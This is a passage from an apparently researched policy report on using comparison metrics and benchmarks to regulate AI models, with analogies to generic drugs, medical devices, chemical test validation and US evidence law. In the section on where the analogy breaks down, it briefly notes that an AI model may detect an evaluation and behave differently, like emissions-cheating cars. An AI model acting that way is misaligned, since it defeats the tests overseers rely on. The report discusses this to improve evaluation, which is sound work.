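| 20 | 64% | 1.9 points |

Each new model adds less risk than the one before, which gives its developer a better excuse, but the total risk keeps rising. With ten models on the market, any one company can truthfully argue that withdrawing its own would only reduce the attacker's chance from 40% to 37%. If all the models had exactly the same weaknesses, the attacker's chance would stay at 5% and a new model would add nothing. A company that relies on this argument should have to show that its model has nearly the same weaknesses as the others.

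The baseline also rises as models improve, much as it can in a chain of reference models under the EU Code. In June 2026, a developer whose model scored 30% on ExploitBench couldn't have cited GLM-5.2, which scored 24%, as an equally skilled open model. Once Kimi K3's weights were available, the developer could have cited that model, which scored 32%. Even then, comparing averages could be misleading, since Kimi K3 never achieved full control of the target program on any of the 41 tasks, and the developer's model might.

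UK AISI stresses that open-weight releases are permanent, because people can copy the files and run them without being monitored. A release can suddenly raise the baseline for marginal risk, and the developer can't lower it again by withdrawing the model. A regulator could limit this effect by fixing the baseline at a particular date, or by making developers compare their models with what people could do without advanced AI. Under either rule, the tenth developer would be held responsible for the same increase in ability as the first, but the regulator would have to set aside the argument that blocking freely available help is pointless.

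### What buyers, developers and regulators need

A relative grade is enough for a buyer choosing between two chatbots today, if both were tested on the same benchmark version and against the same reference. To plan for incidents, the buyer needs the violation rate itself. Suppose a company handles a million requests a month and one in a thousand resembles the benchmark's prompts. A 2% violation rate then implies about 20 bad answers a month, whether the grade is Very Good or Poor.

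Relative and fixed targets both have advantages for developers. A relative target based on small open models is hard to dismiss as impossible, since at least two such models already meet it. But a company can lose a grade because someone else's model improved, which makes it awkward to promise a grade in a long contract. A fixed limit gives engineers a stable goal, but no reason to keep improving the model once they have met it.

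Regulators can use a relative standard to raise expectations without amending the law each year. They shouldn't use it alone for severe harms, because the whole industry may be unsafe. If every model helped with 10% of requests for biological weapons, a new model that did the same would be average but still unacceptable.

The regulator would do better to set both a relative and an absolute limit, for example a violation rate no more than 1.5 times the reference's and never above 1%. The chatbot with a 2% violation rate would fail even in the year when AILuminate would have graded it Very Good. The 1% limit would still be specific to one set of prompts and evaluators, so the regulator would have to review it whenever MLCommons changed either. The regulator would also need to set a much lower limit for weapons than for defamation.

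## How have other regulated fields used comparison metrics?

Regulators of medicines, medical devices and chemicals have for decades judged new products by comparing them with older ones. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses this approach to approve generic pills and to clear most medical devices, and it has worked much better for pills.

### Generic medicines

Regulators once accepted a copy of a drug if it contained the right amount of the active ingredient. *A Short History of Bioequivalence*, by BEBAC, a consultancy in the field, lists cases in which products with equal amounts had different effects. Some patients taking phenytoin, an epilepsy drug, were poisoned after a change of filler. Other phenytoin patients had seizures that their treatment should have prevented.

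US law therefore requires a generic to be bioequivalent to the original, meaning that the body absorbs both at about the same rate and to the same extent. FDA's *Bioequivalence Studies With Pharmacokinetic Endpoints for Drugs Submitted Under an ANDA* (2026) describes the usual test:

1. Healthy volunteers take a single dose of the generic or the original, in random order, and take the other product after the first has left their bodies.
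2. Staff draw 12 to 18 blood samples after each dose and plot the concentration over time.
3. Analysts take two numbers from each curve. The peak concentration, or Cmax, reflects how fast the body absorbs the drug, and the area under the curve, or AUC, reflects how much it absorbs.
4. For each number, they calculate the ratio of the generic's average to the original's, with a 90% confidence interval. Both intervals must lie entirely between 80.00% and 125.00%.

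Analysts work with logarithms. If $g$ and $o$ are the average logarithms for the generic and the original, and SE is the standard error of the difference between them, the interval is

$$\exp\left(g-o\pm t\times\text{SE}\right)$$

where $t$ is about 1.7 for a study with 24 volunteers.

*Comparing Generic and Innovator Drugs* (Davit, Nwakama and colleagues, 2009) traces the 80% and 125% limits to the FDA's medical experts, who decided that for most drugs a 20% difference in blood concentration doesn't matter clinically. The upper limit is 125% because at that level the original's concentration is 80% of the generic's. The FDA had first used an ordinary significance test, which makes a generic more likely to pass when the study is noisy, just as it makes an AI model more likely to pass when the benchmark is small. Very precise studies could also fail products that were almost identical.

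Two drugs show how the current rule works: Budeprion XL, a generic version of the antidepressant Wellbutrin XL, and febuxostat, a gout drug.

| | Budeprion XL, 150 mg (fasting) | Generic febuxostat, 80 mg |
|---|---|---|
| AUC ratio (90% interval) | 98% (91.9–104.4) | 93.1% (86.67–100.00) |
| Cmax ratio (90% interval) | 89% (80.3–98.2) | 91.8% (79.48–105.99) |
| Result under the US limits | Pass | Fail |

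The febuxostat tablet came closer to the original's peak on average but fails because its interval is wider and extends just below 80%. With the same average and spread, about three more volunteers would have been enough for a pass. The study, *Pharmacokinetics and Bioequivalence of Two Formulations of Febuxostat 40-Mg and 80-Mg Tablets*, tested 24 Chinese men and declared the products bioequivalent because it allowed the peak to range from 70% to 143%.

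### Why blood levels can stand in for effect

A bioequivalence study tests whether a generic drug delivers its active ingredient to the bloodstream at the same rate and to the same extent as the original. The maker doesn't have to measure whether patients get better. Davit and colleagues explain that earlier trials have already shown the ingredient to be safe and effective once it reaches the bloodstream, so any product that delivers it in the same way should have the same effect.

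In 2,070 studies of generics that the FDA approved between 1996 and 2007, Davit and colleagues found that the generic differed from the original by an average of 4.35% in peak concentration and 3.56% in total drug exposure (AUC). These averages make the approval system look somewhat better than it is, because they include only studies that passed, and they don't directly measure patients' health. But *Generic-reference and generic-generic bioequivalence of forty-two, randomly-selected, on-market generic products* retested 42 generics of 14 drugs already on sale. All of them passed on AUC against the original, and about one in ten narrowly missed on peak concentration.

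Since July 2009, manufacturers have had to submit their failed studies of a formulation as well as the successful ones. Otherwise a company could keep repeating the study until one passed. A product exactly at the limit has up to a 5% chance of passing one study, but up to about a 40% chance of passing at least one of ten.

For some drugs, a 20% difference is too much. Small changes in the dose of these "narrow therapeutic index" drugs can cause death or lasting disability, or stop the drug from preventing it. The FDA recommends giving each volunteer both products twice, which shows whether the generic varies more from one dose to the next than the original does. *Analysis on the Impact of U.S. FDA's Narrow Therapeutic Index Bioequivalence Criteria* (Anim Anno, Mina and colleagues, 2025) reports that the generic must pass a test of this variability, meet a limit scaled to the original's variability,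 and satisfy the ordinary 80–125% rule. The EU instead narrows the limits for AUC to 90.00–111.11%.

Tighter limits can change how regulators rate a product already in use. According to Pink Sheet's *Watson's Bupropion XL Undone By Outlier Patient, Bankrupt CRO* (2013), the FDA tightened its testing recommendations for tacrolimus, a drug for transplant patients, after approving several generics. New studies suggested that one company's generic might deliver higher concentrations than the original drug, and the FDA downgraded that generic.

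### The tablet that nobody had compared

The FDA approved the 300 mg tablet of Budeprion XL in December 2006 without a bioequivalence study of that tablet. High doses of the drug can cause seizures, so the manufacturer tested the 150 mg tablet and the FDA extended the result to the 300 mg tablet.

In the first half of 2007, 85 patients who had switched from Wellbutrin XL 300 mg to a generic reported problems, and 78 said the generic had stopped working for them. FDA's *Review of Therapeutic Equivalence* (April 2008) attributed the reports to the nature of depression. In trials, 5–8% of patients relapsed within a month even on continued treatment, so among 10,000 people who switched, 500 to 800 would get worse anyway. The FDA also knew that the 150 mg generic reached its peak in two to three hours, compared with five to six for the original, but its equivalence rule set no limit for the time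 to peak.

The FDA concluded that the tablet was sound, but the relapse figures showed only that the complaints could have arisen without any fault in it. The agency eventually paid for a direct comparison in 24 volunteers. FDA's *Bupropion Hydrochloride Extended-Release 300 mg Bioequivalence Studies* (2013) reports that the 300 mg generic released the drug at a different rate and to a different extent from the original. In October 2012, almost six years after the approval, the manufacturer asked the agency to withdraw it. The FDA then had four other companies test their own 300 mg versions, and one of those failed too.

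Pink Sheet's *FDA Generics Research Forges Ahead After Agency’s Bupropion Mea Culpa* quotes the FDA's head of drug evaluation, Janet Woodcock, as admitting that the agency's approach had not produced the right conclusion "in a timely manner". The bioequivalence metric worked as soon as someone applied it to the tablet that patients were taking. An AI developer that benchmarks one version of a model and releases another would repeat the mistake.

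### Medical devices and their predicates

The FDA requires studies in people for some medical devices, such as implantable defibrillators. Artificial joints, infusion pumps and scalpels can take an easier route, known as 510(k) after a section of US law (Herper, 2023, *An FDA pathway to clear medical devices puts patients at risk*). The manufacturer must show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market, called the predicate. In broad terms, the two must have the same intended use, and any differences in technology must not raise new kinds of safety question. The 510(k) route has no general counterpart to the 80–125% rule.

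The FDA chooses the reference product that a generic drug must match, and that product has normally been tested in patient trials, but a device manufacturer chooses its own predicate, which may itself have reached the market by comparison with an earlier device. The chain of comparisons can lead back to a device sold before 1976, when Congress first gave the FDA broad power to review devices before sale. That first device may never have been tested for safety, and each later device may differ a little from the one before.

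The Institute of Medicine, an independent body that advises the US government on health, reviewed the FDA's clearance route for medical devices in 2011 at the agency's request. It concluded that clearance is generally not a finding that a device is safe and effective, and that the route could not be made to assess safety and effectiveness while it rested on equivalence to earlier devices. It recommended replacing the route with a system that would evaluate safety and effectiveness before sale and keep monitoring them afterwards. It did not claim that devices already on the market were generally unsafe, because it lacked the evidence to do so.

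The FDA refused to abolish the route. The route's defenders argue that most new devices are modest improvements, that requiring full trials would delay them, and that reviewers can demand clinical data when they need it. The FDA also describes the comparison as a demonstration of safety. In a definition quoted in Becker's Hospital Review's *2 studies note potential flaws in FDA device approvals*, the manufacturer shows that its device is "as safe and effective" as the predicate. This doesn't show that the new device is safe if the predicate is dangerous.

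In *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations*, Kadakia and colleagues (2023) identified 156 devices cleared through 510(k) that had a Class I recall, the most serious kind, between 2017 and 2021. They could trace the predicates of 127 of these, and 56 (44%) had relied on a predicate with a Class I recall of its own. Becker's Hospital Review wrongly reported this as two in five of all devices cleared through 510(k), when the study sampled only recalled devices.

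The team then looked at newer devices that had used the recalled ones as predicates. Their risk of a Class I recall was 6.4 times that of matched devices whose predicates had no such recall (95% interval 3.6 to 11.4). This doesn't prove that comparison with a recalled predicate caused the later recalls, because some kinds of device may be harder to make safe, and matching may not have removed that difference completely.

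A companion study, reported by MedTech Dive, found that devices whose predicates had three or more ongoing recalls were 81% more likely than average to be recalled. Using a recalled predicate is usually legal, and one of the researchers told Medical Xpress (2023) that closing this loophole would take an act of Congress.

The FDA has tried to improve the choice of predicates within the existing law. In 2018 it proposed steering manufacturers away from predicates more than ten years old. It later let makers of some well-understood devices meet set performance criteria instead of testing directly against a predicate. In 2023 it published draft advice to avoid predicates with unresolved safety problems or design-related recalls. The companion study supports the advice about recalls but not the preference for newer predicates. It found fewer recalls among devices that cited older predicates, which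 have a longer record of use.

Replacing the comparison with a full review wouldn't solve every problem. RAPS's *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation* describes research on 193 high-risk devices that went through the FDA's stricter route. Most features of the devices and their pre-sale studies didn't predict recalls, and the researchers stressed monitoring after sale.

The EU Code's exemption for "similarly safe" models looks more like the device route than the generic-drug rule. The developer picks the reference, and older models can serve as the reference without a full assessment, much as devices from before 1976 can. But the Code is stricter because it requires benchmark scores and allows a reference to lose its status.

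### Validating a chemical safety test

Chemical regulators have to decide whether to trust a test before they use it to judge a product. In 2005, the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that also writes shared test methods for chemicals, published guidance on how to decide. Its *Guidance Document on the Validation and International Acceptance*, known as Guidance Document 34, defines validation as establishing that a test is reliable and relevant for a stated purpose.

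A test's developer first explains what the test is for, how it works and how to interpret the results. One of the OECD's examples is a test that uses a reaction in the lymph nodes of mice to predict whether a chemical could cause allergies in people. A test is relevant if it correctly measures or predicts the effect of interest, and the OECD notes that this is easier to show when the test measures something close to the harm itself.

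A test is reliable if it gives reproducible results within one laboratory, between laboratories and over time. To check this, several laboratories use the same detailed protocol to test reference chemicals whose effects are already known. Samples are preferably coded so that staff expectations can't influence the results. Independent scientists then review the study and must have access to all the data.

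The developer also has to define the test's applicability domain, meaning the kinds of chemicals and responses it works for. Some tests can identify harmful substances but can't show that a substance is harmless. AI capability tests have a similar asymmetry, because their scores are only lower bounds on what a model can do.

An invented example shows why the purpose matters. Suppose a test catches 18 of 20 toxic reference chemicals and clears 16 of 20 harmless ones. A regulator then uses it on 1,000 new chemicals, of which 50 are toxic:

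| | Test flags it | Test clears it |
|---|---|---|
| 50 toxic chemicals | 45 | 5 |
| 950 harmless chemicals | 190 | 760 |

The test would be useful for choosing 235 chemicals to study further, but it would be a very poor basis for a ban because about four in five of the flagged chemicals are harmless.

Many long-established tests never went through formal validation by modern standards, yet some now serve as the reference for judging new ones. A better test could therefore be rated poorly because it disagrees with a flawed older one.

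Validation is also slow. Work on the guidance began in 1998 and took seven years. Zuang (2023), from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, judged that the guidance's principles still held but that its process had not kept up with newer methods such as computer models and organs-on-chips. *Update to OECD Guidance Document 34 on the validation of methods*, from ESTIV, a European society for laboratory toxicology, says the revision will give clearer criteria for when a method is ready for validation.

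### What a US court would ask

Even a validated metric may have to survive a legal challenge. In US federal courts, the best-known test for expert scientific evidence comes from *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, a 1993 Supreme Court case about whether a morning-sickness drug caused birth defects. The Court told judges to check that such evidence is reliable and relevant before a jury hears it, and suggested several factors:

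- whether anyone can test the method, and has done so
- whether other experts have reviewed it and it has appeared in print
- its known or potential error rate
- whether standards control how people apply it
- whether the relevant scientific community generally accepts it

Judges can weigh these factors flexibly, and a method doesn't have to satisfy all of them. In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), the Court added that a judge may exclude an expert's opinion if the gap between the data and the conclusion is too great.

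Bioequivalence would do well on this list. An AI benchmark score would meet some of the criteria, because anyone with access to the model can repeat the test, and NIST and the international network have written guidance on running it. But the relevant error rate is how often the score leads to a wrong conclusion about safety, which a margin of error on the score doesn't measure. An expert could use the scores to support testimony that one model scores higher than another, but under *Joiner* a court could exclude the further opinion that the first model is therefore more dangerous.

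*Daubert* governs evidence in US federal courts and doesn't directly bind decisions by the FDA or the European Commission. Its factors are still a good guide to what a company's lawyers would attack.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Pharmacologists know how a tablet's ingredient reaches the blood, and earlier trials connect that ingredient to its effects, but there is no accepted account of how benchmark scores relate to harm. Kadadekar's compressed models wrote as well as before but refused far fewer harmful requests, which shows that a plausible proxy such as writing quality can badly mislead evaluators about safety. AI evaluators also have no large collection of models whose real-world harmfulness is already known, to serve the purpose that the OECD's reference chemicals serve in chemical testing.

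The older rules also depend on a limited use, which is defined by a generic drug's label, a device's intended purpose or a chemical test's applicability domain. A general-purpose model has no such limit. The EU Code reduces this problem by requiring developers to compare models separately for each risk, but "cyberattacks" is still a much broader category than treating depression with one tablet a day.

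Comparisons may also take too long. The Budeprion case took six years to resolve, and if AI cases took as long, most verdicts would concern models that hardly anyone still used. Regulators could validate the test instead of each product, as the OECD does, and reuse it on later models. This would work only until models became too capable for the test or learned its questions in training.

Finally, an AI model may detect a test and behave differently, as some cars did when their software detected an emissions test. This problem does not arise with tablets, which dissolve in the same way whether or not they are being tested. The OECD's coded samples keep laboratory staff from knowing which chemical they are testing, but an AI evaluator also has to keep the model from detecting the test.

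## What must a convergence metric satisfy to be admissible?

No authority appears to have published a test for whether a convergence metric is sound enough to support a decision about an AI model. Article 51 of the AI Act, in the copy on ai-act-law.eu, doesn't explain what makes a technical tool "appropriate" for identifying high-impact capabilities. The EU Code of Practice asks for "state of the art" risk modelling methods. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, notes that the Code doesn't define the phrase and that there is no consensus on what it covers.

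The eleven criteria below therefore have no official standing. They draw on measurement science, the legal rules for comparing models and contesting evidence, and how regulators check tests of medicines and chemicals. A metric may meet them for one decision but not for another.

### The decision and the harm

A regulator should first write down which decision the metric will inform, which models and which risk it covers, and what will happen to a model on either side of the threshold. An outside reviewer can then look for evidence on each point. If the rule covers agents working in French and all the evidence comes from English chat, the metric is inadmissible for that rule.

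The metric also needs a demonstrated connection with the harm, and most safety benchmarks offer little help with that. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 of them in a paper that first appeared in January and has since been revised:

| What the benchmarks do | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Test only for kinds of failure that are already known | 170 | 81% |
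| Rely mainly or wholly on a pass-or-fail rate | 166 | 79% |
| Use single exchanges instead of conversations | 143 | 68% |
| Base their definitions on an established framework, regulation or social standard | 79 | 38% |
| Distinguish degrees of severity | 36 | 17% |
| Give a principled reason for those degrees | 14 | 7% |

The team sorted the benchmarks by hand and treats the counts as a rough guide. A pass-or-fail rate has some value, but it gives a rude joke the same weight as a recipe for a nerve agent.

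Even an accurate failure rate doesn't measure how much harm a model does. Yu and colleagues also tested chatbots on scenarios about American teenagers' mental health. In those about suicide attempts, an OpenAI model and an Anthropic model both gave inadequate answers 12.5% of the time. The estimated burden of harm was about 14 times larger for the OpenAI model because many more teenagers use ChatGPT. The estimate rests on rough assumptions, but it shows why a regulator has to decide whether it cares about the risk per conversation or the total risk.

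Two studies from autumn 2026 tested whether benchmarks measure what their names suggest. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and kept 48 for their analysis. Two tests of the same concept should rank models in roughly the same order. Tests of knowledge and reasoning mostly did, but for refusal, bias and detection of unsafe content, the correlation between two tests of the same concept was often near zero or negative. A regulator could therefore find model A safer than model B on one refusal test and less safe on another.

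Desai and colleagues don't conclude that the tests are badly made, since a word like "bias" may cover several separate things, but they did find some tests that seem to measure something else. BBQ, a common test of social bias, includes questions such as who is strong, given only that Maria and John often go to the gym together. The right answer is that the passage doesn't give enough information to tell. A model might answer "John" because it is biased or because it reasons badly. Accuracy on BBQ correlated more closely with scores on reasoning tests than with scores on other bias tests, so a new model could look less biased than its predecessor just because it is better at reasoning. BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result in developers' recent launch documents.

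Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, examined HELM Safety, a public leaderboard that averages five safety tests into one score. Four of the five could plausibly measure how reliably a model refuses harmful requests. On three of these, the average pass rate was between 92% and 94%, and almost every model passed almost every question. Only HarmBench, with an average of 67%, separated the models.

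The researchers then asked whether a single tendency to refuse could explain which of HarmBench's 398 usable prompts each of 81 models had passed. They hid a fifth of the results and tried to predict them. The prediction error was 0.322 for the best version with one tendency and fell to 0.258 when they allowed three, one each for direct requests, requests inside a longer scenario and requests for copyrighted text. The findings apply to this set of models, many of which are related, but they warn against treating a model's total score as a measure of a single tendency.

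The prompts include 100 about copyright, 67 about cybercrime and 56 about chemical or biological harm. A model that fails all the copyright prompts and no others gets the same total safety score, 75%, as a model that fails all 56 chemical and biological prompts and 44 of the cybercrime prompts.

To check whether a metric is connected to harm, a regulator could require at least two tests of the same harm in different formats and reject the metric if the tests rank the models differently. It could also check whether the metric still predicts harmful behaviour among models of equal general capability. Both are laboratory checks, so evidence about actual harm would have to come from incident records or experiments with people.

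### Errors, laboratories and changes that don't matter

A regulator needs to know both how often the metric clears a dangerous model and how often it flags a harmless one. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, uses an invented example to show why publishing only one of these rates is not enough. Suppose a red team (people who attack a model to find its weaknesses) can break 90% of unsafe models. If it can break only 10% of acceptable models, surviving the attack cuts a model's odds of being unsafe by a factor of nine. If it can break 85% of acceptable models, survival cuts those odds by only a third, even though the team's success rate against unsafe models is still 90%.

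Evaluators can measure both error rates by running the metric on models already known to be dangerous or safe, without being told which are which. A regulator could start a collection of such models with versions from before and after someone removes the safeguards. Kadadekar's compressed models, whose loss of refusals has been measured, would be useful additions. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build models known to have a dangerous capability, but almost never report how often their own tests catch these models.

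A convergence metric should also give the same result in different laboratories. Desai and colleagues compared their rankings with those from HELM on 14 shared benchmarks. The average correlation was 0.74 on ten of them and 0.25 on the other four, probably because HELM's prompts included worked examples and theirs didn't. These figures are rough because the two datasets had only three models in common. A proper check would involve giving several laboratories the same models and instructions and counting how often they reached the same decision.

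A good metric should change substantially when a change is dangerous and very little when it is harmless. A regulator can test this with pairs of models. Running a model on different chips or rewording the questions should have little effect on the metric, but removing refusals or adding skill in one dangerous field should have a large effect. Changing a test's format doesn't change the models, so it shouldn't change their ranking, but the work of Desai and colleagues suggests that it can. When they separated tests marked by an AI judge from all the others, a shared format predicted whether two tests would rank models alike, but a shared concept did not.

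The pairs should include a model that has only become more cautious, because Desai and colleagues found that models that refuse harmful requests more often also tend to refuse harmless ones more often.

The equivalence margin, which is fixed in advance, must also be justified by how much extra harm is acceptable. Only 14 of 210 benchmarks can justify their severity grades, so few could justify a margin this way.

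### How many trials does a rare failure need?

Some failures matter even if they are very rare. A service that receives ten million risky requests a month will produce 1,000 bad answers if it fails once in 10,000. An ordinary benchmark is too small to detect a failure rate that low.

Suppose a model fails with probability $p$ on each of $n$ independent trials. The chance of seeing no failures at all is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean result would be just 5% likely:

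$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. If 300 trials produce no failures, the failure rate is probably below 1 in 100, and if 3,000 trials produce none, it is probably below 1 in 1,000. Showing that the rate is probably below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a failure, or 29,956 by Kaur's exact calculation.

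The chance that a model gets through with a clean result despite its failures is:

| True failure rate | 520 trials | 2,100 trials | 10,000 trials | 30,000 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59% | 12% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95% | 81% | 37% | 5% |

AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. The largest of the eight test suites that Kaur examined has 2,100. Both are big enough to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 100 but far too small to rule out 1 in 10,000.

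Thirty thousand trials is also a minimum, sufficient only if the model never fails. A single failure raises the upper bound to about $4.7/n$, so the evaluator would need about 47,000 trials to show the same thing. A model that fails once in 20,000 trials, half the allowed rate, has only a 22% chance of completing 30,000 without a failure. A fair rule would have to require more trials and allow a few failures.

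The trials have to be independent, and benchmark prompts often aren't, because their writers produce many variations on the same template. This reduces the effective sample size, as it does for models with correlated errors. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, 30,000 prompts provide about as much information as 8,800 independent ones. Kaur also warns against counting each step of a human attack as a trial, so a hundred messages from an expert, each based on the last reply, count as one trial.

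The trials must also resemble the conditions in which the model will be used. If users make requests that the test left out, a clean result doesn't limit how often the model could fail on those requests. Kaur compared the prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. This is expected, because most users aren't trying to cause harm. A regulator would need a large collection of real attacks, and Kaur knows of none that is public.

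Comparing two models takes even more prompts than testing one. Running 299 prompts without a failure is enough to show that one model fails less than 1% of the time. But an evaluator needs about 3,700 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting that a new model has halved the old one's failure rate from 1% to 0.5%. The eight suites had between a 15% and a 59% chance of detecting that change. By the same formula, detecting that a model has halved a rate of 1 in 10,000 takes about 370,000 prompts per model. A benchmark of ordinary size therefore can't support a claim that a model is twice as safe as its predecessor on a catastrophic risk.

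Kaur nonetheless defends benchmarks against people who consider them nearly worthless, arguing that they can certify a model for common harms. That is mostly right, as long as the prompts resemble real use. Kaur calculates that on 520 prompts, with failure rates around 1%, a clean result is stronger evidence than a single failure. This is less dramatic than it sounds. Both results are evidence that the model is safe, since a model with a 1% failure rate should fail about five times in 520 prompts.

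A regulator shouldn't take this as a reason to dismiss a lone failure when the harm is severe. If a model has given working instructions for a weapon even once, and testers can reproduce them, the model has that ability. No number of clean results can show that another model lacks it, as Kaur also points out.

Kaur assumes that nobody will run more than about 100,000 trials. With that limit, if a failure is rarer than about 1 in 70,000, even a test with no failures can't halve the odds that a model has that failure rate rather than one half as large. For such risks, the paper recommends relying on other evidence instead of asking for bigger benchmarks. Skilled attackers who can reliably tell unsafe models from safe ones are far more useful than extra prompts.

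### The reference, access and the right to object

Someone other than the developer should have assessed the reference model for the risk being evaluated. Otherwise a comparison can carry an old mistake over to the new model, as has happened with some medical devices. The regulator can check this by reading the assessor's report and retesting a sample. It should also reject any reference model that was excused from assessment because of a comparison with another model.

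The regulator must be able to calculate the metric or have someone independent do so. The simplest check is a trial run on one model, with the access, staff and time the regulator will have. At present, outsiders often can't check the arithmetic. In a preliminary review of nine public documents from frontier developers, Kaur found only one harm rate with exact numbers of both failures and trials. Anthropic's card for Claude 2, for example, reports a response worse than a standard refusal on four of 328 prompts. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, and the card doesn't give the number of bad responses among all 1,640, which is closer to what users would experience.

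Testing whether a metric resists gaming requires trying to game it. The regulator can pay an independent team to raise a model's score without making the model safer. If the team succeeds with little effort, developers will too.

Finally, people need a way to challenge a result and to get the metric changed. A developer should be able to see the results for each question and ask a second laboratory to repeat the test. Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend that any policy based on their score let the regulator replace the score when a better technique appears, partly because the models and benchmarks behind it keep changing. An expiry date would force the regulator to review the score. Outside researchers and users should also be able to object to results, because developers have no reason to contest a clearance they didn't deserve.

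### Five candidates

The table applies the criteria to five metrics, with AILuminate as the example of a relative violation rate. "Not shown" means there is no good public evidence that the metric meets the criterion.

| Criterion | Principal-component score | Capability-profile distance | CAPA | CKA | Relative violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated decision and scope | Yes: is the model at the frontier? | Yes: is a modified model new? | Partly: same use suggested | No | For buyers, not regulators |
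| Connection with harm | Indirect | Indirect | Only for shared mistakes | Not shown | Closest: counts bad answers |
| Error rates in both directions | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown |
| Same result across laboratories | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown | Outsiders can't repeat it |
| Responds only to changes that matter | Can miss one dangerous skill | Can miss lost refusals | Can miss gains on a few hard questions | Fails in both directions | Moves when the reference does |
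| Justified equivalence margin | No | No | No | No | Has bands, not tied to harm |
| Rare failures | No | No | No | No | To 1 in 4,000 at best |
| Independently assessed reference | Authority would choose it | Depends on original model | Depends on model chosen | Depends on model chosen | Tested, but not judged safe |
| Feasible access | Yes | Yes | Needs each answer, ideally with probabilities | Needs internal activations | Yes, through MLCommons |
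| Resistance to gaming | Weak: public questions | Not shown | Not shown | Weak: can be altered at will | Better: secret prompts |
| Challenge and revision | Six-monthly updates proposed | None yet | None yet | None yet | Versions, but secret judges |

If a model produces no failures on any of the 12,000 AILuminate prompts, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1 in 4,000 on its failure rate. For a single hazard, with 1,000 prompts, the bound is only about 1 in 330.

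None of the five metrics is admissible as the sole reason for exempting a model from a safety assessment. The relative violation rate comes closest because it measures unsafe behaviour directly, but its moving reference and secret judges would be hard to defend in court. A regulator could reasonably use the principal-component score to decide which models to examine first, if it also examined those just below the threshold. A large profile distance or a low CAPA would be a good reason to retest a modified model, but the opposite result isn't a good reason to skip the retest. CKA isn't ready for either purpose because it is too easy to manipulate.

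### Closer scrutiny or clearance?

A regulator can use the same metric to select models for extra examination or to exempt models from an examination, but the metric's errors have very different consequences in the two cases. For example, among 100 new models, ten of them dangerous, a metric might flag nine of the dangerous models and 18 of the 90 harmless ones.

Suppose first that every model gets an ordinary assessment and the 27 flagged models get an extra one. The metric's false alarms waste 18 extra assessments. The dangerous model that the metric missed still gets the ordinary assessment, which may catch it.

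Suppose that the 73 models without a flag skip the ordinary assessment. This saves 73 assessments and puts one dangerous model on the market unexamined. If an assessment costs €1 million and would have stopped that model, the exemption saves money only if the model does less than €73 million of harm. That might be true of a model that writes spam, but it is very unlikely to be true of one that helps people make a pathogen.

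Kaur turns the cost of errors into a number of trials. If releasing an unsafe model costs $L$ times as much as an unnecessary delay, the regulator should approve the release only when the odds that the model is unsafe are no more than 1 to $L$. Starting from even odds, the number of trials without a failure that it needs to favour half of some failure rate over the full rate is:

| Cost of a wrong release relative to a needless delay | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
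|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 |
| 100 times | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 |

The number of trials required only doubles when the harm is ten times as severe, but it grows tenfold when the failure is ten times as rare. Clearance is therefore hardest for risks that are both severe and rare, which the strictest AI rules mainly address.

A metric used to select models for scrutiny in effect clears the models it doesn't flag if they get no further testing. Vanschoren writes that "a simple numerical score will not suffice" to establish a complete risk profile, and wants regulators to combine benchmarks with red-teaming and other methods. But his tiered scheme generally exempts low-scoring models from further safety benchmarks, so the screen effectively clears them.

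The same problem arises in *Evaluating Metrics for Safety with LLM-as-Judges* (2025), where Clegg, Hawkins and colleagues consider how a hospital might use AI to prepare risk assessments before surgery. They suggest having several AI judges check the output with a set of weighted metrics, and sending critical cases to a human when the judges disagree. This is a sensible use of disagreement, but if nobody reviews the remaining cases, they are cleared because the judges agree, and similar judges may agree because they have made the same mistake.

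In a medical example from Clegg and colleagues, an AI's summary leaves out that a patient once took the cancer drug bleomycin. Such patients can suffer severe lung damage from the high levels of oxygen used in anaesthesia, even years later. Judges who see only the summary may all approve it. According to the paper, the only way to check for omissions at present is to compare the output with the original records by hand.

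Other researchers would also not clear a model for deployment on evaluation results alone. Yu and colleagues consider today's safety benchmarks inadequate for claiming that a model is safe to deploy, and warn that good results can create a false sense of security. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in AI evaluation, cautions against using benchmark results alone to assure policymakers that a model is safe. It cites Bean and colleagues' review of 445 articles on AI benchmarks, which found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Pacchiardi and colleagues offer their measures of change as one part of a broader assessment.

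There is a reasonable case for going further and letting test results support some claims of safety. The EU Code already allows a limited form of clearance for similarly safe models, which spares scarce experts some needless work. Kaur would let a clean benchmark support a claim of safety when the harm is common enough for the test to detect. Refusing all such claims could also make developers less willing to run and publish good tests, since a better test would never benefit them.

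Clearing a model by comparison seems defensible only if the metric measures the harmful behaviour itself, failures are common enough for the test to find, and an independent body has assessed the reference model. For biological weapons or loss of control, where one failure could be catastrophic, a favourable comparison should at most affect the order in which evaluators do their work.

A regulator should fully assess a random sample of the models it clears, since that is the only direct way to learn how often the metric lets a dangerous one through. The estimate will stay imprecise for years because there are so few models. If the regulator audits 20 cleared models and finds no problems, up to 14% of the models it clears could still be dangerous.

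## What happens when the metric becomes a target?

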